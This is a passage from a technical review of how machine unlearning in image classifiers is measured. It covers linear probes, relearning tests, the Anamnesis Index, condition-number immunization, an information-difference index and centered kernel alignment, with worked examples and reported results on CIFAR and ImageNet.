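class 3: (0, −0.866)

The features of class 1 images are now all zero, so a head without constants gives all three classes a score of zero on them. A head with constants can still recognize class 1. One such head has w₁ = (0, 0), w₂ = (0, 1), w₃ = (0, −1) and b₁ = 0.5, with the other constants zero.

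| Image from | Scores (classes 1, 2, 3) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Class 2 | 0.5, 0.866, −0.866 | 2 |
| Class 3 | 0.5, −0.866, 0.866 | 3 |

Every answer is correct, because a class is easy to recognise when it is the only one whose features are all zero. Real networks are less tidy, but this calculation fits the result of Cai and colleagues, who recovered most of the forgotten classes from POUR-P, a version of POUR, with both linear and non-linear probes.

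Jung and colleagues propose one-point contraction, which trains the network to move the features of all forgotten images towards the origin while keeping its accuracy on the rest. If the features are zero and the head's constants are equal, every class gets the same probability, so the prediction is as uncertain as possible. The gradient for the head's weights, (p_k − y_k) z, also goes to zero as z does, so training on the forgotten images barely changes these weights. Jung and colleagues report that one-point contraction was the only method in their comparison to withstand their linear map.

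The gradient for the constants is p_k − y_k, which doesn't vanish. If the forget set is one whole class and the contraction also works on new images of that class, a new head can learn to label everything near the origin as that class, as in the table. The linear map is a weaker test here because it sends all the forgotten images to the same point, so the original head gives them all the same label. One-point contraction should work better when several classes share the origin, because no head can then distinguish them, although a head can still detect that an image belongs to one of them. It should also work better for individual images drawn from many classes.

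Gao and colleagues introduced heads tied to class means, which had mixed results under a linear probe. With these heads, probe accuracy on one forgotten class of CIFAR-10 fell from 85.29% to 31.16% for UNSIR and from 74.79% to 60.68% for SCRUB. It fell much less for random labels (to 85.71%) and SalUn (to 84.68%), and rose slightly for NegGrad+. Random labels and SalUn were still well above the retrained network's 77.35% in this experiment, although Gao and colleagues write that these versions consistently do better than retraining.

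### What the probe trains on

The choice of training images can by itself determine how accurate a new head is. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) trained new heads on the retain set only, for a small vision transformer that had unlearned part of CIFAR-100. Forget accuracy was essentially zero for every method, even IU, whose original head still classified almost all of the forget set correctly. A head trained without examples of a class learns not to predict it, however good the features are. Near-zero forget accuracy from a new head is therefore meaningless unless its training data included the forgotten classes.

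Probe accuracy also depends on the images tested. After Lee and colleagues used random labels to make a CIFAR-10 network unlearn a class, a probe on the network reached 98.05% on the forgotten training images, compared with 98.40% for the original network. On test images of the same class, it reached 72.97%, compared with 86.40% for the original. The drop on test images suggests that unlearning removed some general information about the class, which accuracy on the training images alone would not have shown.

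### How powerful the probe should be

A powerful probe might learn the task by itself instead of reading out information already in the network's features. To test for this in language models, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, in which every word gets an arbitrary label. If a probe does as well on the arbitrary labels as on the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

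Memorising is less of a problem for image classes, since memorising arbitrary labels for training photographs doesn't help with new ones. The bigger danger is that the probe learns the class from features that any network would have. An untrained network is a useful control because its features depend only on the architecture and the raw image, so the 25.5% it reached with five images on CIFAR-10 can't be leftover knowledge. A retrained network is a stricter control, since it has also learned useful features from the other classes.

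A weak probe has the opposite problem, because it can miss class information that is still in the features. Suppose that one class's features lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another's at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two classes, so a linear probe fails, but a small non-linear network can separate them perfectly. Cai and colleagues' non-linear probes show that this problem also arises in practice. The strongest probe that is practical to train is the right choice for showing that a class is gone. To show that unlearning left more class information than retraining would, a probe with few images and little flexibility can be better, as the CIFAR-10 prototypes illustrate.

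### Which layer the probe reads

Most probes use the features just before the head. By the data-processing inequality, earlier layers contain at least as much information about a class as later ones. So a method that removes this information only from the last features can leave it in earlier layers, and someone with the weights could train new upper layers on top of those layers to recover the class.

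Accidental forgetting follows this pattern. In the two-task experiment of Davari and colleagues, probes on the first two blocks of the ResNet improved by 1.08 and 1.26 points after the second task, the next three lost at most 1.12 points, and only the last block lost more. Trivedi and Melwani found that probes on the first three blocks kept between 100% and 104% of their accuracy, while the probe on the last block kept 76%.

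High probe accuracy in early layers is weak evidence of leftover knowledge, because these layers detect edges, colours and textures, which a network can learn from almost any photographs. An audit would have to compare the unlearned and retrained networks' probe accuracy at each of several layers.

### Readable information and used information

A successful probe shows that the features contain enough information to predict the class, but not that the network uses that information, because the probe has its own weights.

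Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, separate the two questions. They treat each pattern that a layer detects, such as a curved edge, as a direction φ_i in feature space. Later layers read this pattern with weights of their own. Performance can fall because the direction moves and the old weights no longer fit, or because the pattern itself becomes harder to read. They measure how readable a pattern is by its allocated capacity:

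C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / sum over all j of (φ_i · φ_j)²

If φ_i is perpendicular to all other directions, its capacity C_i is 1. If there is one other pattern, both directions have length one, and the cosine between them is 0.5, C_i is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. If φ_i then shrinks to half its length, C_i falls to 0.5, because the other pattern now interferes more. Without any overlap, shrinking wouldn't matter, since a new head could compensate with larger weights.

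One study tested which kind of failure had caused forgetting in a vision transformer trained on five tasks of two CIFAR-10 classes each. It built a new head from the current directions of each task's most important patterns, weighted by their original importance, rather than training one on labels. This should have restored accuracy if misplaced readout weights had been the only problem. It clearly did so only for the first task, and the study attributes most of the loss on the others to patterns that had become fainter. The experiment is small and depends on an approximate method for finding the patterns, but it is evidence against the idea that forgetting always happens in the head.

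Removing information is a more direct way to test whether a network uses it. In language models, Elazar and colleagues deleted the directions that a probe relies on and then checked whether the model's own predictions changed. The same test on a classifier that has supposedly forgotten frogs would show whether it still uses frog features to recognise toads.

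## Relearning tests and how they can mislead

Relearning tests directly measure how quickly the whole network relearns a class. A linear probe can't show this because it keeps the feature extractor frozen. Piggyback learning accuracy is the accuracy the network reaches after a fixed amount of retraining, and relearn time is the amount of retraining it needs to reach a set level of performance.

### Readout functions

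Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) made early use of relearn time in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*. They imagine an attacker who has a network's weights w and computes a function f(w) to learn about the forget set. They call f a readout function. Examples include accuracy on the forget set, the network's confidence on the forgotten images, and the time it needs to relearn them.

Let S be the procedure that is supposed to remove the forget set D_f from the weights. By their definition, S succeeds for a given readout function f if

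KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | D_r) ) = 0

The first distribution describes the readings from networks that trained on all the data D and then went through S. The second describes the readings from networks that trained only on the retain set D_r and then went through S₀, which can be any change that doesn't use the forget set, including no change. The definition compares distributions because training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data give different weights. If the distributions are equal, no one can tell from a reading whether the network ever trained on the forget set.

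The definition counts only what the forget set adds. For example, if the training data consist of faces, it doesn't count the fact that the deleted photographs show people with two eyes, because anyone can guess that.

A procedure can succeed for one readout function and fail for another. Golatkar and colleagues tested a method called "hiding", which deletes the forgotten class's row from the last layer. On one class of CIFAR-10, it had an error of 100% on the forgotten images and 0% on the retained training images, the same as a retrained network. They also prove that no readout function can give a larger KL divergence than the one between the weight distributions of the network after forgetting and the retrained network. Equal weight distributions would therefore protect against every attacker, but nobody knows how to compute these distributions for a deep network. In practice, researchers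 have to choose a few readout functions without knowing whether they are good ones.

Relearn time changed the ranking of the methods. Gradient ascent also had errors of 100% and 0%. The paper's main method, which adds the most noise to the weights that matter least for the retained data, looked slightly worse, with 100% and 2.6%. The researchers then retrained each network on the forgotten data until its loss fell below a fixed threshold. Hiding, gradient ascent and the other simple methods recovered quickly, while the noisy networks took longer and were closer to a network that had never trained on the data.

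For the CIFAR-10 class, the calculated upper limit on the information left after adding noise was about 458,000 nats, or 660,000 bits. The true amount may be far smaller, but such a high limit guarantees very little, so the case for the noise method depended mostly on its relearn time.

### The Anamnesis Index

A relearn time means little by itself, because it depends on the network, the dataset and the training settings. It also depends on how much accuracy the network must regain before the test ends. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, noticed that some unlearned networks regained most of their accuracy in very few steps but took a long time to regain the rest. If the test runs until full recovery, such a network appears to have forgotten a lot.

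Their Anamnesis Index (AIN) addresses both problems. It counts the training steps until accuracy on the forgotten classes is within a margin α of the original network's, then divides by the same count for a retrained network:

AIN = rt(unlearned network, α) / rt(retrained network, α)

Suppose the original network classified 90% of the forgotten class correctly and the margin is 5 points, so the target accuracy is 85%. If a retrained network takes 120 steps to reach it and an unlearned one takes 30, the index is 30/120, or 0.25. An unlearned network that takes 108 steps scores 0.9.

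The best score is 1. Chundawat and colleagues read a much lower score as a sign that the network still contains information about the class, and suggest that the cause may be a few easily reversed changes in the final layers. They described last-layer fooling a year before Koh and colleagues named it. A score far above 1 is also bad, because it suggests that unlearning changed the weights enough for an outsider to detect it. Chundawat and colleagues recommend a margin of 5–10%, since a wide margin pushes every score towards 1 and a very narrow one makes the scores unstable.

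Chundawat and colleagues' own results show that the ratio is fragile. Their best method trains a new network to copy the original on artificial images that don't resemble the forgotten class. Forget accuracy was 0% in every experiment, and with one type of network the index ranged from 0.30 to 0.81. But with two other networks on CIFAR-10 it was 211 and 212. They explain that the retrained network reached the target accuracy within a single pass through the data, which made the denominator tiny. Both unlearned networks had also lost a lot of accuracy on the kept classes. One fell from 84.83% to 56.83%, and this damage may have slowed its relearning.

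The index can also give a perfect score to a network that has forgotten almost nothing. Their weaker method left a small network with 99.37% accuracy on the handwritten digit it was supposed to forget. Its index was still 1, presumably because digits are so easy to learn that the retrained network also reached the target accuracy by the first check. The index is therefore useful only alongside forget accuracy, and only when the retrained network needs a reasonable number of steps to reach the target.

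Relearning tests are still used in 2026, but in other forms. Tran and Woo's relearning convergence delay adds up the error remaining at each step, so it doesn't require a target accuracy. Suppose two networks both reach 90% accuracy at the tenth step, but one was at 85% after the first step and the other stayed at 5% until the ninth. Their relearn times are equal, but the second has a much larger total error. Tran and Woo report the sum over 100 steps, since in practice it has to stop somewhere.

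### Relearning from five images

Yong and colleagues use relearning to check whether differences in the features have practical consequences. They fine-tuned unlearned networks on only five examples from the forget set and counted the epochs, or passes through those examples, until accuracy on test images of the forgotten class reached 90%. They did the same with ten retrained networks. Besides SCRUB, they tested three unlearning methods that had also brought forget accuracy to practically zero:

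- **SSD** shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set.
- **POUR-D** is a version of POUR that retrains the feature extractor by distillation.
- **Amnesiac** trains the network on wrong labels for the forgotten images.

The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which they trained a linear probe on all the data.

| Network | Runs that recovered | Epochs to 90% | Retain accuracy at recovery (%) | Probe accuracy on the forgotten class (%) |
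|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 35.89–57.71 | 45.14 |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79.07–82.63 | 70.24 |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 76.79–78.01 | 70.24 |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0 | 46.02 |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | Not reached | – | 74.68 |

Judged only by relearning speed, SCRUB forgot the least. But by the time its networks "recovered" the class, they misclassified every test image from the other nine classes, most likely because they labeled every image as the forgotten class.

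A network can easily learn this from five images with the same label. In the head, the gradient for the forgotten class's constant is p_k − 1, which is negative, so every step of gradient descent raises that constant. The gradients for the other constants are positive, so those constants fall. With enough steps, the network will label every image "airplane", which gives 100% accuracy on airplanes. Adding a large number to one constant would do the same in an untrained network. Last-layer changes can therefore distort a relearning test in the opposite direction, by raising accuracy on a class that the features may not distinguish at all.

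Retain accuracy distinguishes these cases. SSD and POUR-D reached 90% on the forgotten class while still classifying more than three quarters of the other test images correctly. A network can do this only if its features separate the forgotten class from the rest. The retrained networks took longer to reach 90% and lost much more retain accuracy in the process. The relearning score of Dehghani and colleagues also uses both quantities.

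The evidence for SSD and POUR-D is good but comes from few runs. The ranges leave out the runs that never reached 90%, including three of the ten retrained networks, so the typical difference from retraining may be larger than the table shows.

Amnesiac's results were the opposite of SCRUB's. It passed the relearning test completely, since none of its networks recovered within the epochs Yong and colleagues allowed. Yet a linear probe was more accurate on its features than on those of any other network in the table. The probe was trained on 5,000 images of the class and the relearning test used five, so the class may still have been present in a form that five images can't reveal. More epochs or other training settings might also have changed the relearning result.

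Damage to the network can slow relearning too. In Tran and Woo's experiments on Tiny-ImageNet, SalUn had a long relearning delay, which would normally count in its favour. But after it removed 30% of the classes, the network's accuracy on the retained training images was 56.9%, compared with 92.7% for a retrained network.

### Slow relearning with all the information in place

A network can also relearn a forgotten class slowly even when its features still contain everything about that class. A linear head can make up for any feature scale with larger or smaller weights, but the scale affects how fast gradient descent finds those weights.

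Suppose a linear head is trained to predict y = z₁ + z₂ from two uncorrelated features, z₁ and z₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss is half the mean squared error. Starting from weights of (0, 0), gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 reaches the best weights, (1, 1), in one step.

Now suppose that someone divides the second feature by 100 before releasing the network. The best weights become (1, 100), and they still predict y perfectly. The first weight again reaches its goal in one step. But the gradient for the second weight is a hundred times smaller than before, and the weight has to travel a hundred times as far. Each step removes only one ten-thousandth of the remaining error:

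| Steps | Second weight (best value 100) | Error left in the second direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2 | 36.8% |
| 50,000 | 99.3 | 0.7% |

A higher learning rate hardly helps, because the first weight diverges once the rate exceeds 2. Even the best fixed rate, just below 2, leaves about 82% of the error after 1,000 steps.

The loss now has curvatures of 1 and 0.0001, and their ratio, the condition number, is 10,000. With the original features it was 1.

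A relearning test that stopped after 1,000 steps would suggest that the network had lost most of its ability to use the second feature. Multiplying that feature by 100 restores the old speed immediately. Solving for the weights directly also removes the delay, and this is possible for any linear head with a squared loss. *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, by Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, uses a formula of this sort to remove data from a model whose adjustable part is linear. The formula multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures. In the example, the gradient for the second weight at the start is −0.01 and the inverse curvature is 10,000, so one step moves the weight by exactly 100.

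A linear probe trained by gradient descent for a fixed number of steps has the same problem as the head in the example. Weight decay makes it worse, because it penalises the large weight that the shrunken feature needs. With a weight decay of 0.0005, a common setting in these experiments, the best second weight is 0.01/(0.0001 + 0.0005), or about 17 instead of 100. The probe would then miss 83% of the second feature's contribution however long it trained. Scaling every feature to the same spread before training the probe avoids this in the example, although strongly correlated features can still cause a high condition number.

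### Networks designed to resist fine-tuning

Some researchers produce slow relearning on purpose. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, want to release networks that are hard to adapt to a harmful task but remain useful for others. Their theory covers a linear feature extractor θ and an attacker who trains a new linear head by gradient descent. If X contains the harmful task's inputs, one per row, the matrix of curvatures for the new head is

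H = θᵀ Xᵀ X θ

For a loss with positive curvature in every direction, a standard result limits how far the head's weights w_t can be from the best weights w* after t steps:

‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖²

where κ is the condition number of H. A high κ allows very slow progress. They call a network immunized if it meets three conditions:

- Its features give the harmful task a much higher condition number than the raw inputs do.
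- They don't raise the condition number of the original task.
- The network still performs well on the original task.

None of these conditions requires the best possible accuracy on the harmful task to fall. In the linear case with an invertible θ, it can't fall, because if weights v work well on the raw inputs, the weights θ⁻¹v make the same predictions from the features (Xθθ⁻¹v = Xv). Zheng, Bai and colleagues mention this property as an advantage, since it preserves performance on the original task. But it also keeps the same accuracy on the harmful task available to anyone who doesn't rely on plain gradient descent.

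Immunization isn't always possible, even in this limited sense. The two tasks share one feature extractor, which can slow learning on one task and not the other only if their inputs vary in different directions. When the main directions of variation are the same for both tasks and rank in the same order of size, no θ can raise one task's condition number while lowering the other's.

In a test on house price data, the original task was to predict the size of a plot and the "harmful" one was to predict the sale price. The method multiplied the condition number of the harmful task by 18.9 and that of the original task by 0.053. The effect was smaller in deep networks. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, where the harmful task was to recognise car models, the factors were 2.4 and 0.70 respectively, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.24% to 62.36%. For a vision transformer, the factors were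 7.9 and 0.32, and accuracy rose by one point.

New heads learned the car models more slowly on both immunized networks than on those from competing methods. This could mean that the features for cars had become badly scaled or that they had partly disappeared, since the argument about invertible features doesn't apply to deep networks. Calculating the best linear head directly, without weight decay, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

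SOPHON has a similar goal, which it calls "non-fine-tunable learning". During training, it repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the network on a restricted task, then changes the starting weights so that the simulated fine-tuning works poorly. This is meant to trap the network in a region that ordinary training can hardly escape. In its experiments, fine-tuning a protected network took about as much work as training one from scratch, or more.

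This result is useful to a company that wants to discourage misuse, but it is weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks. A network with random weights has no knowledge of the restricted task, so missing knowledge alone can't explain why another network learns the task even more slowly. Something about the slower network's weights must be making training harder. The same reasoning applies to an Anamnesis Index far above 1 and to the negative areas that Ding and colleagues report for their pruned networks.

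### What happens under another optimiser

If slow relearning comes from the scale of the features, it should depend on the optimiser. Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. In the two-feature example, the second weight therefore takes steps about as large as the first's, despite its tiny gradient. Adam can't always fully correct a bad condition number, because it rescales weights individually and the slow direction may combine many weights.

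Tran and Woo test this with an unlearning method that tries to increase the relearning delay. At each step, the method mixes some fresh random weights into the network, on the assumption that untrained weights have a higher condition number than trained ones. Under plain gradient descent on Tiny-ImageNet, the resulting networks had a long delay and accuracy close to a retrained network's.

Tran and Woo then applied the method to Stable Diffusion, a network that generates images from text, to stop it from producing nude images. Plain gradient descent can't train this network, so they measured the delay with Adam. The earlier result reversed, and the networks designed to relearn slowly relearned slightly faster than those without the additions. Adding noise to an existing unlearning method called ESD reduced the delay from 538.0 to 524.1, and adding gradient ascent as well reduced it to 517.2.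 With SalUn as the starting point, the delay fell from 530.4 to 525.4 with noise and to 506.5 with both. Tran and Woo attribute the reversal to Adam.

The differences are only 1–5%, and the results have no error bars. The experiment also changed the task and the type of network along with the optimiser, so Adam may not be the cause. Still, the advantage seen under gradient descent did not carry over.

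SOPHON's resistance held under the five optimisers in its own tests, so not every method of this kind depends on one training rule. But a method that resists several optimisers can still leave the features readable, and relearning tests alone can't rule this out.

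## Measuring information and similarity inside the network

A relearning test can't separate the information a network retains from how easily the network trains, so some researchers measure the features directly. They either estimate how much information the features contain about the forget set or calculate how closely the features resemble those of a retrained network.

### Information about the forget set

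Jeon and colleagues estimate the mutual information between the features Z of a layer and a label Y, which is 1 for images in the forget set and 0 for all others:

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the features, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information can't be higher than H(Y). One class of CIFAR-10 makes up 10% of the images, so the ceiling is

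H(Y) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469 bits

This ceiling is less than one bit because always guessing "not in the forget set" is already right 90% of the time. For one class of CIFAR-100, the ceiling is 0.081 bits.

Nobody can calculate I(Z; Y) exactly from a limited number of images with hundreds of features each. Jeon and colleagues estimate it with InfoNCE, a training loss that rewards a network for matching things that belong together. For layer ℓ, they:

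1. freeze the network up to layer ℓ,
2. rebuild the later layers with new random weights and add a linear layer, which gives a function f that turns the features into a vector of d numbers,
3. give each of the two labels its own trainable vector, g(0) and g(1),
4. train f and g on batches of images to maximise the following average.

average over images of log [ exp(f(z) · g(y)) / average over the batch's labels y′ of exp(f(z) · g(y′)) ]

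The result is high if f(z) fits the vector of the image's own label better than it fits the vector of a typical label from the batch. It is a lower bound on the mutual information, and it is close to the true value only if f and g are flexible enough and well trained.

With two labels, this is an ordinary probe in disguise. In a large batch, about 10% of the labels are 1 and 90% are 0. If we weight exp(f(z) · g(0)) and exp(f(z) · g(1)) by these shares and scale them to add up to one, we get a predicted probability q(y | z) for each label. The fraction in the formula is then q(y | z) divided by the label's share of the data, so in bits

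estimate = H(Y) − average of −log₂ q(y | z)

The last term is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier that predicts whether an image belongs to the forget set. The estimate is 0.469 bits if the classifier always assigns a probability of 100% to the correct answer, and 0 if it predicts a 10% chance of membership for every image.

On CIFAR-10 the estimates are roughly 0.3 to 0.45 bits. As with linear probes, they are high even for the retrained network. The original and retrained networks hardly differ in the early layers, and most of the gap appears in the later layers.

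### The information difference index

The information difference index (IDI) expresses what is left after unlearning as a share of this gap:

IDI = Σ ( I(Z_u; Y) − I(Z_r; Y) ) / Σ ( I(Z_o; Y) − I(Z_r; Y) )

Z_u, Z_r and Z_o are the features of the unlearned, retrained and original networks, and the sums run over layers. Suppose the estimates for two layers are 0.44 and 0.43 bits in the original network, 0.42 and 0.35 in the retrained one, and 0.43 and 0.39 in the unlearned one. The IDI is then (0.01 + 0.04) / (0.02 + 0.08), or 0.5. A network that matches the retrained one scores 0, and one with the original network's features scores 1. A negative score means the probe found less information than in the retrained network, which Jeon and colleagues call over-unlearning.

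To save time, Jeon and colleagues use only the last two blocks of a ResNet-18 and the last three of a ResNet-50. The table shows their results for one class of CIFAR-10 and five classes of ImageNet-1K. Their version of gradient ascent is NegGrad+.

| Method | IDI on CIFAR-10 | IDI on ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Head distillation | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SalUn | 0.936 | 0.343 |
| Random labels | 0.830 | 1.002 |
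| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.671 | 0.102 |
| Gradient ascent (NegGrad+) | 0.334 | 0.328 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 0.293 | 0.239 |
| COLA | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| SCRUB | −0.056 | 0.517 |

Head distillation scores exactly 1 because it changes only the head. On CIFAR-10, all these methods had a forget accuracy of almost zero, but their IDI ranges from about 0 to 1. Gao and colleagues found a similar order with linear probes, except that NegGrad+ fell below the retrained network.

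Several IDI scores differ greatly between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K. SCRUB's score goes from just below the retrained network's to halfway between the retrained and original networks' scores, and fine-tuning's falls from 0.671 to 0.102. A method's IDI on CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor predictor of its IDI on other datasets.

Jeon and colleagues checked the index by training new heads on 2% of the CIFAR-10 training data. With the retrained network's features, the new head classified at most 41% of the forgotten class correctly. With features from SalUn and random labels, it classified over 82% correctly, in line with their high IDI. This helps confirm the index, but both tests train a probe on labelled images, so they would tend to be wrong in the same cases.

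COLA ("collapse and align") is the unlearning method that Jeon and colleagues designed to remove information from the features. It uses only the retain set. In the collapse phase, it trains the feature extractor with a contrastive loss, which falls when images of the same class have similar features and images of different classes don't. The retained classes shrink into tight clusters, and Jeon and colleagues expect the forgotten images to get drawn into them because the training no longer keeps those images apart. In the alignment phase, COLA adds a new random head and trains the whole network on the retain set as usual. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.36%, compared with 95.64% for the retrained network. Nothing in the loss forces the forgotten images into other clusters, so the low IDI is an experimental result that may not hold for every dataset.

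When the images to forget are individual ones scattered over all classes, the forget-set label would be of little use, so Jeon and colleagues use the forget set alone to estimate the information about each image's class. On CIFAR-10, random labels then scored 0.084, far below the 0.830 they scored for forgetting a whole class, while SalUn still scored 0.861.

A low IDI can also mean that the features are ruined, so Jeon and colleagues warn against using the index alone. When they reset the last ten layers of the ImageNet-1K network to random weights and trained them again, the IDI was −0.051, but test accuracy was 65.78%, compared with 75.88% for the retrained network. Summing over layers can also hide problems, because too much information in one layer and too little in another cancel out.

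When several classes are forgotten, the two-valued label also doesn't measure whether the probe can tell them apart. One-point contraction would get a high IDI if it worked perfectly, because the probe only has to recognise the forget set.

### What the estimate measures in a deterministic network

A trained classifier normally gives the same features every time it processes the same image. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains why this is a problem for measures of information. If the activation functions are strictly increasing, as tanh is, different images get different features, so the features identify the image and keep all the information it contains about any label. The true mutual information between the features and the label is therefore the same in every layer, whatever the weights.

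Every CIFAR-10 training image is either in the forget set or not, so the true value in such a network would be 0.469 bits, whether the network is original, retrained or unlearned. The IDI would then be zero divided by zero.

ResNets can lose information because their activation function replaces negative numbers with zero. But two different photographs will hardly ever get exactly the same 512 features, so the true mutual information probably stays close to the ceiling in these networks too. If so, the measured differences must come mostly from the estimation method.

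An older estimate, which sorts features into bins, shows this. Suppose two frog images have the feature values 0.10 and 0.11 and two cat images have 0.12 and 0.13. The feature identifies the class perfectly, but with bins of width 0.1, all four images fall in the same bin and the estimate is 0 bits. Multiplying the feature by ten raises the estimate to 1 bit, although the information hasn't changed. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that earlier experiments with binning had actually measured how tightly the features cluster.

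*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) correctly notes that the information features contain about a class label is always finite, unlike their information about the image itself, so a suitable estimator can come close to the true value. But here a perfect estimator would return nearly the same number for every network. The IDI is useful because its probe is imperfect and measures only how much a network of limited size, trained for a limited time, can extract from the features.

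An untrained network is good evidence for this reading. Random weights lose very little information about an image, but Jeon and colleagues report an IDI of −1.281 for an untrained network on CIFAR-10 and −2.955 on CIFAR-100. Its features are much harder for the probe to use than a retrained network's.

The choice of probe therefore matters. Jeon and colleagues build it from the remaining layers of the network, so it is deep for early layers and almost linear for the last one. Some of the measured decline in information from layer to layer may come from the probe getting weaker. Comparing different networks at the same layer is fairer, because the probe has the same structure each time. But Jeon and colleagues train the probe with gradient descent, so badly scaled features could still lower the IDI, just as they slow relearning.

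### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) needs neither labels nor training. It compares how two networks arrange the same images. Let X and Y contain the two networks' features, with one row per image, and subtract the mean from each column. Then XXᵀ is a table with the inner product of the features for every pair of images, and

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / ( ‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖ )

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up the products. ‖XXᵀ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of XXᵀ. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It is 1 if the similarities between pairs of images in one network are proportional to those in the other.

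Rotating the features, reordering them or multiplying them all by the same nonzero number does not change CKA, and neither does adding the same vector to every image's features. For a rotation Q, the new table is XQQᵀXᵀ, which equals XXᵀ. This invariance is desirable because two networks can learn the same patterns and store them in a different order. CKA is also computed without the head, so changing only the last layer does not affect it.

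However, CKA is a poor measure of information. It can fall after an invertible linear change to the features, as Yong and colleagues point out, although a new linear head can undo any such change. In the relearning example, dividing one of the two features by 100 lowers CKA from 1 to 0.71.

CKA can also miss an important loss or gain of information. Suppose a network has two uncorrelated features, one with ten times the standard deviation of the other, and only the weaker one distinguishes the forgotten class. Deleting the weaker feature reduces a probe's accuracy to chance, but CKA between the old and new features is still 1/√1.0001, or about 0.99995. This happens because CKA weights each feature by its variance, and the squares in the formula increase the imbalance.

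The network in Yong and colleagues' own proof is a more extreme case. It differs from a retrained network only by a fixed vector added to the features of the forgotten images. If we calculate CKA on the forget set alone, subtracting the mean removes this vector, so CKA is exactly 1, as it is on the retain set.

### Closer to the original than to the retrained network

*Are We Truly Forgetting?* used CKA to compare nine unlearning methods after each removed 100 random classes from an ImageNet-1K network. All nine methods produced features closer to the original network's than to the retrained network's.

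Gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn had only 5–10% similarity to the retrained network, because they had badly damaged the features. By contrast, pseudo-labelling averaged 87% similarity, and DUCK, which moves each forgotten image's features towards the centre of the nearest wrong class, averaged 86%. Both were slightly above the original network's 85%.

We would expect an unlearned network to be somewhat more similar to the original than to the retrained network, because it starts from the original's weights, while the retrained network comes from a separate training run. The study used one retrained network as its standard and scored it as 100% similar to itself, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from random differences between training runs.

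The study combines similarity with usefulness in one score for the features:

AGR = (1 − gap in nearest-neighbour accuracy) × CKA with the retrained network

Both parts use photographs from other datasets, such as the household objects and birds mentioned earlier, and a perfect match with the retrained network gives 1. The overall score, H-LR, is the harmonic mean of AGR and AGL, the study's accuracy score:

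H-LR = 2 / (1/AGL + 1/AGR)

DUCK had the highest H-LR, 0.90 (AGL 0.96, AGR 0.85), followed by pseudo-labelling with 0.89. The study doesn't list an AGR for the original network, but its other figures give (1 − 0.038) × 0.846, or 0.81. A network that masked the 100 outputs and left all features alone would have the same AGR. If its AGL were 0.93, its H-LR would be 0.87. For randomly chosen classes, H-LR can therefore hardly distinguish the best methods from a change to the last layer alone.

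The reason is that a network can learn nearly the same features from the 900 remaining classes. The study's second scenario, Top Class-wise Forgetting, therefore chooses the classes to forget based on the later task. It averages the features of each class in both datasets and removes the ImageNet-1K classes most similar to those of the later task. The table compares the two scenarios, with 200 bird species as the later task.

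| Network | Bird accuracy, random classes removed (%) | Bird accuracy, most similar classes removed (%) | CKA with retrained, random (%) | CKA with retrained, most similar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.4 | 43.4 | 82.1 | 69.7 |
| Retrained | 36.9 | 23.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 43.3 | 37.3 | 84.7 | 75.0 |
| DUCK | 39.0 | 33.6 | 83.2 | 78.2 |

Retraining without the most similar classes nearly halves accuracy on birds. Pseudo-labelling and DUCK lower it much less, so they leave features that a network could not have learned from the remaining classes. This is stronger evidence than the CKA values alone, because the difference is large and nearest-neighbour accuracy measures it without any training. The masked network would now have an H-LR of about 0.70, compared with 0.77 for both real methods.

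Both methods' AGR falls as the number of similar classes rises from 100 to 300, but their AGL scores hardly change. Measuring accuracy alone would therefore miss the failure in the harder scenario.

### An audit against ten retrained networks

To measure how much retrained networks differ from one another, Yong and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 ten times without one class of CIFAR-10, using different random seeds, and calculated CKA for every pair. The reference interval was 0.777 to 0.836 on the forget set and 0.914 to 0.936 on the retain set. So a perfect unlearning method should have a forget-set CKA of about 0.8 with a retrained network here, rather than 1.

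They then resampled the ten networks 10,000 times, recalculated the interval each time and counted how often each tested network fell outside it. They classified a network as "detected" if it fell outside in at least 95% of the resamples, as "no signature" if it did so in at most 5%, and as inconclusive otherwise.

Another retrained network, kept out of the reference group, passed. Its forget-set CKA was 0.800, and it fell outside the interval 0.09% of the time. All seven unlearning methods fell outside the interval every time. The table shows six of them, along with linear-probe accuracy on the forgotten class.

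| Network | CKA, forget set | CKA, retain set | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.580 | 0.916 | 98.20 |
| Retrained | 0.800 | 0.926 | 45.14 |
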